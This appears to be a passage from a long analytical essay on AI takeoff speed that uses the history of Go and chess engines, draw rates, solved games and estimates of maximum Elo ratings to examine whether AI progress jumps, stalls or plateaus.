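The scale of DeepMind's effort supports Christiano's view that Go had been neglected. Fifteen to twenty people worked on the first AlphaGo, and its largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program had used. Facebook had only one or two people working on its Go program at the time. Chess had received this kind of attention much earlier. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* contrasts AlphaGo's sudden rise with Deep Blue, which a dedicated team at IBM built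 over more than a decade.

Christiano generalises this into a contrast between innovation and industry. New inventions can improve in jumps while few people work on them, but they have little effect on the world then. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane needed years of improvement before it mattered much, and by then many people were working on aircraft. As a technology becomes valuable, more people look for improvements, and each person adds less to what the others have already found. Christiano therefore expects big jumps to become rarer as AI becomes important.

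AI Impacts' data loosely fit this view. Of 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, 13 had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Only two of the six trends that came close to measuring how well a product serves its main purpose had such a jump. People presumably work hardest on a product's main purpose, so jumps should be rarer there if Christiano is right. But six trends are very few, and a Go program's rating also measures how well it serves its main purpose.

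Yudkowsky replies that a small technical step can produce a large step in ability. In a passage that Issawiki quotes, he wrote that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Its technical ancestors would not have appeared as a smooth series of ever-stronger Go players. He expects general AI to follow this pattern more strongly, because an almost complete system may be nearly useless. Someone with 95 percent of the technology for an artificial bacterium that can reproduce would not get even 10 percent of the bacterium's effect.

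The two also disagreed about the atomic bomb, which Christiano regards as close to the limit of how abrupt a technology can be. He pointed out that it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky answered that one could surely find a graph on which even nuclear weapons looked like business as usual, especially a graph of destruction per dollar. AI Impacts examined that measure and found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosives more cost-effective, although its evidence is weak. A technology that changes warfare, as the bomb did, can therefore show a huge jump on one reasonable measure and no clear jump on another.

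Go programs probably improved so quickly both because Go had been neglected and because neural networks were a better method. Facebook's program, built by a tiny team, also used neural networks, and it gained two or three dan ranks within a few months, shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. At the old rate, that would have taken two or three years, so the method was powerful even without DeepMind's budget. But if dozens of teams had been working on Go, one of them would probably have tried neural networks earlier, on weaker hardware, and the improvement would have come in smaller steps.

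### What spending on AI implies

AI research has been funded on the scale of an industry since well before 2026. AlphaGo Zero probably cost about $10 million, according to AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*, which describes it as the largest AI experiment up to that time. In September 2021, Christiano described the field as already raising tens of billions of dollars. These figures are not directly comparable, since the first is for a single experiment and the second is for a whole field. Even so, no newcomer could now outspend everyone else in AI as easily as DeepMind did in Go.

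AI Impacts estimated that around the time of AlphaGo Zero, the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Growth at a steady rate is already part of the trend, so it should make progress fast but not cause a jump. Judged by spending alone, AI research looks much more like Christiano's industry than like Go in 2014.

A new method can still produce a jump without heavy spending, as the cheaply trained Stratego program Ataraxos showed. Pointing to spending also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's claim that AI will become far more useful once it passes some threshold, because he expects this to happen however many people are working on it. Christiano accepts that progress would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI grew the way AlphaZero's playing skill did. But he expects more gradual progress, with systems that could transform themselves in hours arriving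 years after systems that would need two years to do it.

Ten years is also too high a threshold for deciding which jumps in AI would be dangerous. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents, so a jump of the same number of years is a larger gain in a faster field. If a laboratory suddenly moved two years ahead of the trend in 2026, AI Impacts would not count the jump as a discontinuity, but everyone else would have two years less to prepare for what the laboratory had built.

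## Whether chess engines slowed down after passing the best humans

Chess engines have been superhuman for twenty years, long enough to show how quickly they improved after passing the best human. If AI tended to stall near human level, or to accelerate after passing it, engine progress should have slowed or sped up around 2006.

It shows no obvious one. The AI Impacts ratings for the best engines of 1957, 2006 and July 2020 give these average rates:

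Before: (2,902 − 800) ÷ 49 years = 43 points a year

After: (3,558 − 2,902) ÷ 14 years = 47 points a year

Both rates are rough. Rating estimates for machines of the 1950s and 1960s commonly range from 800 to 1,200, and starting from 1,200 would cut the first rate to 35 points a year. The later ratings come from the Swedish list of chess computers, whose testers switched to faster machines several times. AI Impacts notes that the average program on the list gained 120 points around the time of the 2008 switch, so hardware probably accounts for almost a fifth of the 656 points gained after 2006.

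On the Swedish list alone, which goes back to 1984, progress slowed slightly, from 58 points a year before 2006 to 47 afterwards. But hardware improved throughout, so a stricter test compares years in which the top engine ran on the same type of computer.

| Period | Computer | Top rating | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2,709 to 2,935 | 38 |
| 2008–2016 | 2.4 GHz Q6600, four cores | 3,238 to 3,366 | 16 |
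| 2017–2021 | 3.6 GHz Ryzen, eight cores | 3,406 to 3,578 | 43 |

Progress slowed soon after engines passed the best humans, and the top rating hardly moved between 2008 and 2013. Progress then returned to its old pace, even though engines were by then too strong for games against humans to help improve them. Developers never needed a human who could beat an engine, because they test changes by playing versions of the engine against each other.

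The list's last years look more like a real plateau, with its top rating rising by only 13 points between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, when the testers stopped publishing it. This is partly because they were slow to add new engines. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) included Stockfish, the strongest open-source engine, only up to version 13, although version 14 had come out in 2021. A larger reason is that ratings had become a poor measure of differences between top engines.

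### A neural network takes over evaluation

Until August 2020, Stockfish judged positions with a formula that human experts had written. Its developers then added a small neural network to judge them, an idea from shogi (Japanese chess). They trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions.

The network had to be fast because an engine evaluates millions of positions per second. One move changes only a few pieces, so Stockfish updates the affected part of the network's calculation and keeps the rest. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the project's wiki, reports that when the developers switched off this shortcut in a 2023 version, the engine examined 46 percent fewer positions per second and lost about 68 points.

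Even with the shortcut, the network halved the engine's speed, according to *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Better evaluation of positions more than made up for this. Version 12, the first full release with the network, came out on 2 September 2020 (*New engine releases 2020*). Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that it was about 130 points stronger than version 11. *Useful data* also records a tournament of very fast games between versions 7 and 15, in which version 12 led version 11 by between 174 and 217 points, depending on the openings. No other step between consecutive versions reached 100.

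At 47 points a year, a gain of 130 to 217 points equals roughly three to five years of progress, and it came within a year of version 11. The jump was about as large as the one in 2008, and well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

Stockfish also kept improving after it adopted the network. In that tournament, with unbalanced openings, the four releases before version 12 gained an average of 58 points each, and the three after it gained an average of 74. Some of the later gains came from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by self-play. Its developers gave the Stockfish team billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and the team used them to train a larger network for version 14. By then, Stockfish was at least 400 points ahead of its 2016 version, a gain of about 80 points a year.

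### The releases up to September 2026

Stockfish's developers publish two figures for most releases. One is the gain in Elo over the previous main version. The other is based on game pairs, in which two engines play the same opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. An engine wins the pair if it scores more than one point out of two.

| Version | Released | Elo gain | Pairs won for each pair lost |
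|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 15 | April 2022 | 36 | 9 |
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | Up to 50 | Up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | Up to 46 | Up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | About the start of February 2026 | Up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | 5 September 2026 | Up to 44 | More than 3 |

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) gives the date for version 19. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) reproduces a rating list computed on 8 February 2026 that already included version 18.

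The last three releases gained a total of 136 points in a little over three years, or 43 points a year, the same as the average from 1957 to 2006. The individual releases gained about 39, 33 and 75 points a year, and these rates vary partly because the developers decide when to publish. By 27 November 2026, the engine tester Stefan Pohl had measured a further gain of 15 points in slow games since the last of these releases, although a sample of 3,000 games leaves considerable uncertainty.

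These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Each is an "up to" figure from matches against the previous version, and adding them assumes they carry over to older opponents. The four published gains since version 15 add up to 186 points. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports a direct match between version 15 and a build made four days before version 19. That match showed a gain of 131 points, plus or minus 13, which is nearly a third lower and works out to about 30 points a year. Different openings and time limits may explain some of the gap, but it is still a reason to treat 43 points a year as a high estimate.

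The table also shows that version 15 gained fewer Elo points than version 17, but won twice as many pairs for each pair it lost. How often the games ended in draws probably explains this.

### How draws shrink a rating gap

Top engines now draw almost every game they play against each other from the normal starting position. Uski's *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2* reports games between Stockfish 17.1 and a newer development version, played in November 2025. When each player had one minute plus a small addition for each move, 98 of 100 games were draws, and when the time was doubled, all 100 were draws.

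Draws have become more common as engines have improved. In tests from 2021, engines played copies of themselves that had twice as much time. An engine rated about 2,700 drew 39 percent of these games, Stockfish 11 drew 65 percent, and Stockfish 14 drew 84 percent.

This matters because every draw pulls the two engines' scores closer together. Suppose a share *D* of the games are draws, and the stronger engine wins a share *q* of the rest. Its expected score is

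E = 1/2 + (1 − D)(q − 1/2)

As *D* approaches 1, the score approaches one half and the rating lead approaches zero, whatever *q* is. The table shows the Elo lead of an engine that wins nine games for every loss, and of an engine that never loses.

| Share of draws | Lead with nine wins per loss | Lead with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 382 | Unlimited |
| 50% | 147 | 191 |
| 90% | 28 | 35 |
| 98% | 6 | 7 |

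When 98 percent of games are draws, even an engine that never loses can lead by only 7 rating points, so ratings at the top of a list bunch together. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists eight engines within 33 points at Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces. Stockfish 18 is second, 8 points behind Reckless.

Testers start engine games from unbalanced openings so that fewer end in draws. *ELO rating*, a Lichess forum discussion, explains why this works. White's normal advantage is worth only about a fifth of a pawn, so an engine has to make many small mistakes before a drawn position becomes a lost one, and top engines rarely make enough of them. Testers instead choose openings in which White is about equally likely to win or draw, so one small mistake can change the result. Each engine plays both sides of the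 opening, so neither benefits from it.

With these openings, the superfinals of the Top Chess Engine Championship had 36 to 52 draws per 100 games in the five seasons up to April 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*. In the last superfinal, Stockfish beat Reckless by 41 wins to 23, a lead of about 63 Elo points. Both engines were newer than the versions on Banks's list, but the contrast shows that a small gap on such a list can mean little.

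The rating gap measured with unbalanced openings also depends partly on how unbalanced they are. Pohl, who compiles such openings, warns that a draw rate below 45 percent shrinks rating gaps again. If White's advantage is too large, each engine wins with White and the pair of games ends 1–1.

Another solution is to ignore draws and calculate the rating from wins and losses alone. Blass (2021) suggested this in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* Another tester, Ed Schröder, recalculated a rating list this way. Stockfish 11 came out at 3,649, version 12 at 3,934 and version 13 at 4,098. Version 13 gained 164 points over version 12, while the Stockfish project had claimed at least 35. The new ratings were uncertain by 50 to 70 points because so few games remained after the draws were removed.

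Counting pairs also cancels the wins that come only from having White in a favourable opening. The counting method matters for results such as the September 2026 match against version 15, in which the newer build won 223 games, lost 43 and drew 234.

| What is counted | Result | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 340 points out of 500 | 131 |
| Wins and losses only | 223 to 43 | 286 |
| Game pairs | 182 won, 5 lost, 63 tied | 307 |

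All three leads come from the same 500 games. The newer build lost 43 games but only five pairs, so it made up for most of its losses by winning the same opening with the other colour.

The same effect probably explains version 15's lower figure. A contributor to *ELO rating* writes that the Stockfish project stopped testing with balanced openings when it released version 16, because so few games had a winner. If version 15's 36 points came from balanced openings, draws would have compressed that figure, and the later figures of 44 to 50 would look larger even without faster progress.

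### Where progress has flattened

Some chess programmers and fans say engines have stopped improving in any way that matters. A precise version of this claim, from the *ELO rating* discussion, is that Stockfish has gained no more than 5 points since version 14 in slow games played from the normal starting position on good hardware.

Nobody in the discussion gives a match result for that figure, but the figure fits other evidence. *Useful data* compares version 17 with version 14 over tens of thousands of games, at two speeds. The pair score in the table is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, with 2–0 results counted twice. This scale differs from Elo, so pair scores can be meaningfully compared only with others in the same row.

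| Version 17's lead over version 14 | 10 seconds per player | 60 seconds per player |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 165 | 164 |
| Pair score, balanced openings | 155 | 205 |
| Pair score, unbalanced openings | 185 | 221 |
| Extra time version 14 needs to draw level | About 6 times | About 16 times |

When both engines had more time, the Elo gap with balanced openings fell by a third. In games lasting hours, it could plausibly fall to a few points, as claimed. But the pair score rose with the extra time, and it was similar for both sets of openings. Version 17's superiority was more consistent in longer games, but draws made the Elo gap understate it more.

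The last row of the table doesn't depend on the choice of rating scale, because it uses only the point at which the two engines are equal. At a minute per game, version 14 would need an estimated 16 times as long as version 17 to match it. This is an extrapolation, since version 17 was still ahead at eight times, the longest handicap tested. Three major releases therefore produced a large improvement, even though it would hardly change the results of slow games from the normal starting position.

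Progress has almost stopped when measured by results from the normal starting position with plenty of time, but it continues when measured by Elo with unbalanced openings, the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, or the time needed to reach a given standard of play. Judging by the pair ratios, progress appears to have slowed somewhat since 2023. Version 15 won 9 pairs for each one lost and version 16 won up to 12, while the three releases since have won between 3 and 4.5, although version 19 had only seven months to improve on its predecessor. Test conditions changed too much over those years to say how large the slowdown is.

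The chess record is evidence against the idea that AI progress naturally stalls once it passes the best humans. The flattening came later, when engines seldom made a mistake big enough to lose. Extra skill began to make less difference to game results before the growth of skill itself slowed, so judging engines only by their results against each other from the normal starting position would lead to the false conclusion that research had stopped producing improvements.

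Improvements may have become harder to find even though the pace stayed steady, because Stockfish's developers had far more computing power and training data in 2026 than engine programmers had in 2006. The Stockfish project reports that it trained version 18 on more than 100 billion positions from Leela.

### Go engines after 2017

Go engines also kept improving after AlphaGo Zero. Draws do not hide these gains, because White normally receives compensation that includes half a point, so one side always wins.

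The clearest public record comes from KataGo, an open-source engine that learns through self-play. Its first serious training run, in February 2019, ended at barely superhuman strength. On the project's own scale, its best network was rated 908 in June 2019 and 1,919 in June 2020. Part of this gain of about 1,000 points came from using a larger network, but the rating of networks the same size as the 2019 one still rose by 737 points. The ratings come mostly from games between KataGo's own networks, and its developers warn that large gaps might not exactly predict results against other engines.

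The 2020 run also contained a misleading plateau. The main network's rating barely changed between day 117 of training, when it was 1,687, and day 145, when it was 1,690. The developers then reduced the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes in response to each batch of games, and the rating rose by 229 points in under two weeks. The learning rate had caused the plateau, and the network was still far from the limit of what it could learn.

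Volunteers have continued training KataGo since November 2020 and had contributed 106 million games by late 2026. KataGo released stronger networks in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and its newest network is its strongest. In August 2026 it switched to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models.

The size of the gain since 2020 is harder to establish. The public run's ratings use a different zero from the earlier ones, and *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* lists one older network at about 13,227. The ratings also come from games in which every network examines the same number of positions, which favours large, slow networks. KataGo's developers estimate that doubling a network's speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 points, so a network that takes twice as long per position needs a lead of about that size before it is stronger in practice. They say the new transformers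 are stronger even after allowing for speed, since they are also more efficient. In September 2026 they reported a training problem that was probably holding the transformers back, and expected further gains from fixing it.

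## What a skill ceiling is, and what solved games show about it

Draws made Stockfish seem to stop improving when it had not, and an unsuitable training setting made KataGo seem to stop improving too. Either plateau could be mistaken for a skill ceiling, a term people use to mean at least four different things.

One kind of skill ceiling is perfect play, which is set by a game's rules. A player who always secures the best result the position allows cannot do better by becoming more intelligent. Chess must have this ceiling because it has no dice or hidden cards. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that almost everyone believes the starting position is a draw, although nobody has proved it. In poker, perfect play is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

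A measure can also have a ceiling of its own. A win rate cannot go above 100 percent, however much better the winner becomes.

Chance limits what skill can earn in games such as poker and backgammon. Suppose luck alone decides a share *L* of the games, with each player winning half of those, and the better player wins all the others. The better player's score is

E = 1 − L/2

If luck decides half the games, even the best possible player scores only 75 percent, a lead of 191 Elo points. An engine that draws half its games and wins the rest has the same lead, so luck and draws narrow rating gaps in the same way. Luck matters less in a long match, though. A player who wins 60 percent of single games wins a 101-game match about 98 percent of the time.

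A method or a group of players can stop improving while better play is still possible. For example, poker professionals rarely used overbets before Libratus, although the rules had always allowed them.

| Kind of ceiling | Noughts and crosses | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect play | A draw, and easy to learn | Unknown, probably a draw | Almost reached in two-player limit hold 'em |
| Top of a bounded measure | No losses | No losses to humans, which engines have achieved | A win in every long match |
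| Chance | None | None, except who plays White | Large in a short session |
| Plateau of a method or group | None among practised adults | Human endgame play before computers | Professional betting before Libratus |

Noughts and crosses is a misleading model for harder games because a player reaches every skill ceiling at once. A practised adult plays perfectly, so they never lose and have nothing left to learn. Chess engines have reached the ceiling on results against humans, but they still don't play perfectly.

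### What it takes to solve a game

Researchers can compare players with perfect play only where they know what perfect play is. They distinguish three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution proves the result of perfect play without showing how to achieve it. In Hex, for example, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the correct result for every position that could arise.

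Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, weakly solved English draughts by proving that perfect play leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends. Starting from finished games and going backwards, they calculated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the opening until the lines they needed reached one of those positions. To prove that a player can always draw, they had to consider every move by the opponent but only one adequate reply to each, so the forward search took only about 10^14 steps.

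The project to solve checkers started in 1989 and took 18 years, including a break of about five years to wait for better computers. Schaeffer and colleagues say their program Chinook was much stronger than any human by 1996, so it took another 11 years to get from superhuman to perfect play.

The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had come remarkably close to perfect play. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts only seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of Tinsley's life. (The 2007 paper counts three losses between 1950 and 1991, while the essay implies five, perhaps because the essay includes casual and exhibition games.) Since draughts is a draw with perfect play, Tinsley must have made at least one mistake in each loss that turned a draw into a defeat. He may have made other such mistakes that his opponents failed to punish.

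Tinsley's opponents also rarely tested him. Most played for a draw from the start, whereas Chinook played riskier moves to create winning chances. In their 1992 match, Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. Those 39 games accounted for two of his seven losses in 45 years. His nearly perfect record against people showed that he was far better than they were, but it overstated how close he was to perfect play.

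Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, weakly solved Othello, a disc-flipping game with about 10^28 positions, and found that it is also a draw. He began with the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves and used the engine Edax to estimate the value of each. He then predicted the results of 2,587 of them, chosen so that if every prediction was right, the starting position had to be a draw. To check the predictions, he solved about 1.5 billion later positions exactly, and every prediction was correct.

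Edax was therefore already very good at judging the positions that mattered most. But these positions were not a random sample, because Takizawa chose a set that would keep the proof small and gave Edax extra time on positions that looked close to a draw. He also suspects that Edax makes large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games, which would explain why some apparently one-sided positions took so long to solve.

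Human experts had predicted a draw in both games long before anyone could prove it, and before anyone could play well enough to achieve it every time.

Chess is much further from being solved. It has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and draughts has roughly the square root of that number. Researchers have strongly solved only chess positions with up to seven pieces. These solutions take up 140 terabytes and include a win that takes 545 moves.

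Even endings with few pieces were harder than experts had thought. Chess players believed that a rook defending against a queen had to stay close to its king. The programmer Ken Thompson calculated the ending and found that the rook could often move away from its king and hold out for up to 31 moves. Regan recounts that in 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed the first time, but after extensive study he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

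### Perfect players can get different results

The solutions of draughts and Othello guarantee at least a draw, but they do not always show how to punish an opponent's mistake. A player of either game can therefore be perfect, in the sense of never losing, and still win fewer games than another perfect player.

Two perfect players can have different ratings, as noughts and crosses shows. Suppose both always move first against the same opponent, who picks the first reply at random and then plays perfectly. One player opens in a corner, after which only one of the eight possible replies avoids defeat. The other opens in the centre, after which four do. The corner player wins seven games in eight, the centre player wins half, and the remaining games are draws. Their scores of 94 and 75 percent correspond to rating leads of about 470 and 190 points over the opponent, so the two players would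 be about 280 points apart if their ratings came only from these games.

The same thing happens in Nine Men's Morris, an old board game that researchers have strongly solved and that is also a draw with perfect play. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that sorts drawn positions into classes and aims for those where the opponent is more likely to make a mistake. When the program aimed for one kind of drawn ending, its opponents almost always made a losing mistake before reaching it.

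### The rating of a perfect chess player

If perfect players can have different ratings, perfect play has no single rating. Several people have still tried to estimate how high a chess rating could go.

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, based an estimate on the quality of players' moves. He used the engine Rybka 3 to value the moves available in thousands of positions from games by players with known ratings. The error of a move is the amount by which it falls short of the engine's first choice, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is already well ahead. A statistical model then predicted the average error that players at each level would make on a common set of positions. It was 0.088 for players rated 2,200 and 0.057 for players rated 2,700. A straight line through these averages and the four between them gives

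Rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error

A player with no errors would therefore be rated 3,571.

This requires extending the line nearly 900 points beyond the strongest players in the data, who are only 500 points above the weakest. Zero error also means agreeing with Rybka 3, which is itself imperfect. In his later teaching notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan puts the strength of the engine analysis behind the newer data at about 3,100 to 3,200 and warns that any estimate above 3,100 needs other evidence. One line fitted to games from late 2024 reaches zero error at 3,193, well below the ratings of current engines. The method can measure human players, but its zero-error rating probably reflects the strength of the judging engine more than that of perfect play.

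A different argument uses draws. If chess is a draw, even a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who gets through the game without a losing mistake, and a strong player should manage this occasionally. Suppose a player rated *R* can score at least a share *p* of the points against any opponent. By the Elo formula, nobody's rating can then exceed

R + 400 × log10((1 − p)/p)

Regan has made this argument several times, with different assumptions about who could hold a draw and how often.

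| Year | Player | Assumed minimum score against anyone | Highest possible rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Vladimir Kramnik, rated 2,800 | 1% (one draw in 50 games) | About 3,600 |
| 2017 | Stockfish, rated 3,226 | 10–15% | About 3,530–3,610 |
| 2025 | Stockfish 17 | 25% | The 3,800s |

The 2017 estimate comes from the blog post *Truth From Zero?*, which equates the assumed score with drawing two or three games in 20. Since a draw is worth half a point, that score would take four to six draws. Two or three draws would put the limit nearer 3,700.

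Nobody can test these assumptions directly, because no perfect player exists. In a comment on the post, Peter Gerdes objected that a perfect player could work out in advance where a particular engine would go wrong and steer the game there. Regan answered that the engine should sometimes choose at random between moves of nearly equal value, so that an opponent could not predict its mistakes. He also said that an opponent scoring more than 90 percent would refute the 2017 assumption. Stockfish's progress suggests that this assumption was at least close to failing. Version 14 was at least 400 points ahead of the 2016 version, and a 400-point lead corresponds to a score of 91 percent. Slower games would probably have produced more draws and a smaller lead.

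In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, puts the limit at about 4,000 Elo. He argues that a sufficiently strong player can always steer the game to a draw, so extra skill beyond that level wins no more games. He developed the argument partly in a conversation with ChatGPT and gives no calculation for the figure. One reader replied that he had estimated 3,800 around 2010 by extrapolating the rising share of draws in engine games, and that he now thought 3,700 might be more accurate.

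If chess is a draw, Friedel's argument is a good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is. A player who moved at random would occasionally draw with a perfect player. If the random player had 35 legal moves on each of 40 turns, and only one was safe each time, it would draw about once in 10^62 games. The Elo formula then gives a limit of about 25,000 points above random play. Regan's draw-based limits are far lower because he assumes that a grandmaster or a strong engine would draw with a perfect player much more often than once in 10^62 games.

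Other games may have higher limits. *Truth From Zero?* reports that DeepMind's programs were more than 1,500 points ahead of the best humans at Go and shogi, but less than 700 ahead at chess. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of only 100 points. Regan suggests that Go's limit may be higher because its games are longer and a tiny difference can separate a win from a loss. A program's lead over humans therefore depends on the game as well as on how much better the program plays.

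### When a cheap system catches up

The choice of measure also affects whether a cheap AI system can catch up with an expensive one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better hardware and from software improvements that spread through the field. Effective compute grows exponentially for both, but faster for the developer whose spending grows.

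On any bounded measure that never falls as computation increases, the gap between a system with more computation and one with less eventually shrinks to nothing. Both follow the same curve towards the same limit, but the one with less computation gets there later. On an unbounded measure, the gap can last forever or keep growing.

Win rate and Bradley–Terry strength show the difference because both describe the same games. Suppose strength is proportional to computation, and the cheap system's strength doubles every year while the expensive system's quadruples. Both systems start equal in strength to a reference opponent that never improves, and no game ends in a draw.

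| Year | Cheap system's win rate against the reference | Expensive system's win rate against the reference | Expensive system's Elo lead over the cheap one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 94.1% | 241 |
| 5 | 97.0% | 99.9% | 602 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 1,204 |

After ten years, the two systems get almost the same results against the reference opponent. But if they played each other, the weaker system would win only about one game in a thousand.

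A measure must also grow fast enough for the gap to last. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for unbounded measures that grow in a reasonably regular way, the threshold is the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. Taking the logarithm of two exponentials gives two straight lines, whose ratio settles at a constant, and taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. The gap closes on any measure that grows more slowly than this double logarithm. If Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation, it grows much faster than the threshold, so the gap keeps widening.

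Chess results against humans have followed the bounded pattern. A cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion, so a supercomputer would add almost nothing. Extra strength still matters between engines, but if chess is a draw with perfect play, the advantage it gives is limited, because no player can have infinite odds against an opponent who sometimes draws. In small games such as Hex, ratings level off as programs approach perfect play.

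Tests of language models have the same ambiguity. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so an improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks trivial, even though it cuts errors by a factor of ten. The length of the tasks a model can complete, by contrast, has no obvious upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what people need the system for. If a system becomes dangerous once it can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability, cheap systems will eventually be dangerous too. But if attackers are competing with defenders who also use AI, the size of one side's lead may matter more than any fixed threshold.

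This result applies to the long run. The gap on a bounded measure usually widens before it closes, as it does in the first two years of the example, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long that takes. The main lesson for takeoff is that an ability may still be growing when its test score levels off near 100 percent.

### Plateaus that later ended

People have also mistaken the limits of a method for the limits of a game. In 1990, Hans Berliner, whose team had built the chess machine Hitech, and several colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search would not produce world-championship chess in the foreseeable future unless programmers also added more chess knowledge. That same year, the team behind a rival machine, Deep Thought, predicted that deeper search could raise its rating to 3,400. Regan judges that its successor, Deep Blue, ended up between the two forecasts. Deep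 Blue was strong enough to beat Kasparov in 1997 but was still far below 3,400.

The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for an even longer period, over six decades, but rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman Go program would have chosen.

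The improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, around the time Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine, became available. Players could now try their own ideas against a superhuman program and see its replies, which they could not do with AlphaGo's published games.

Copying the programs explains only part of the improvement. About 40 percent came from moves that players could have memorised from the programs, and the other 60 percent from moves that differed from the programs' choices. Shin and colleagues also found that professionals played more moves that nobody had tried before, and that the quality of such moves had risen.

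The long plateau was therefore below both the limit of the game and the limit of what human brains could learn about it. Thousands of professionals had studied Go full-time and learned from one another, yet they still improved once they could learn from stronger programs. The study measures average move quality, so it does not show that ordinary professionals now play better than past champions. The programs also remain stronger than any human player.

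## How far the strongest programs still are from perfect play

Chess and Go are too large to solve, so nobody can directly measure how far a program is from perfect play. Ratings help little with the strongest programs, because the best chess engines mostly draw with each other and never lose to people. Handicap games avoid this problem by giving the weaker player a head start big enough to make the result uncertain. Researchers can also train an opponent specifically to beat a program, which shows how exploitable the program is.

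### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

A chess player gives "material odds" by starting the game without one of their pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman helps run a project that adapts Leela Chess Zero to play this way. In *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), he estimates that starting without a knight is about three times as large a handicap as starting without a pawn. A missing rook is about four times as large, and a missing queen about eight.

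Ordinary engines are badly suited to giving odds because they choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. Against such replies, a player who is a knight down should lose whatever they do, so the search gives little preference to moves that set difficult problems. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the Leela odds project began when a Leela developer suggested using "contempt", a setting that makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. The odds versions also avoid exchanging pieces because, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4.

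Training for odds play made a large difference. At 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move, the engine Komodo Dragon had the best earlier result against grandmasters at knight odds, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a network trained for odds won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The two scores, 33 and 83 percent, are 400 Elo points apart. Most of the gain probably came from learning to play lost positions well rather than from better chess in general, though the opponents were different and the Lenderman match was unofficial.

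| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Queen | Nakamura, 2025 | Bullet (about a minute) | Drawn match |
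| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

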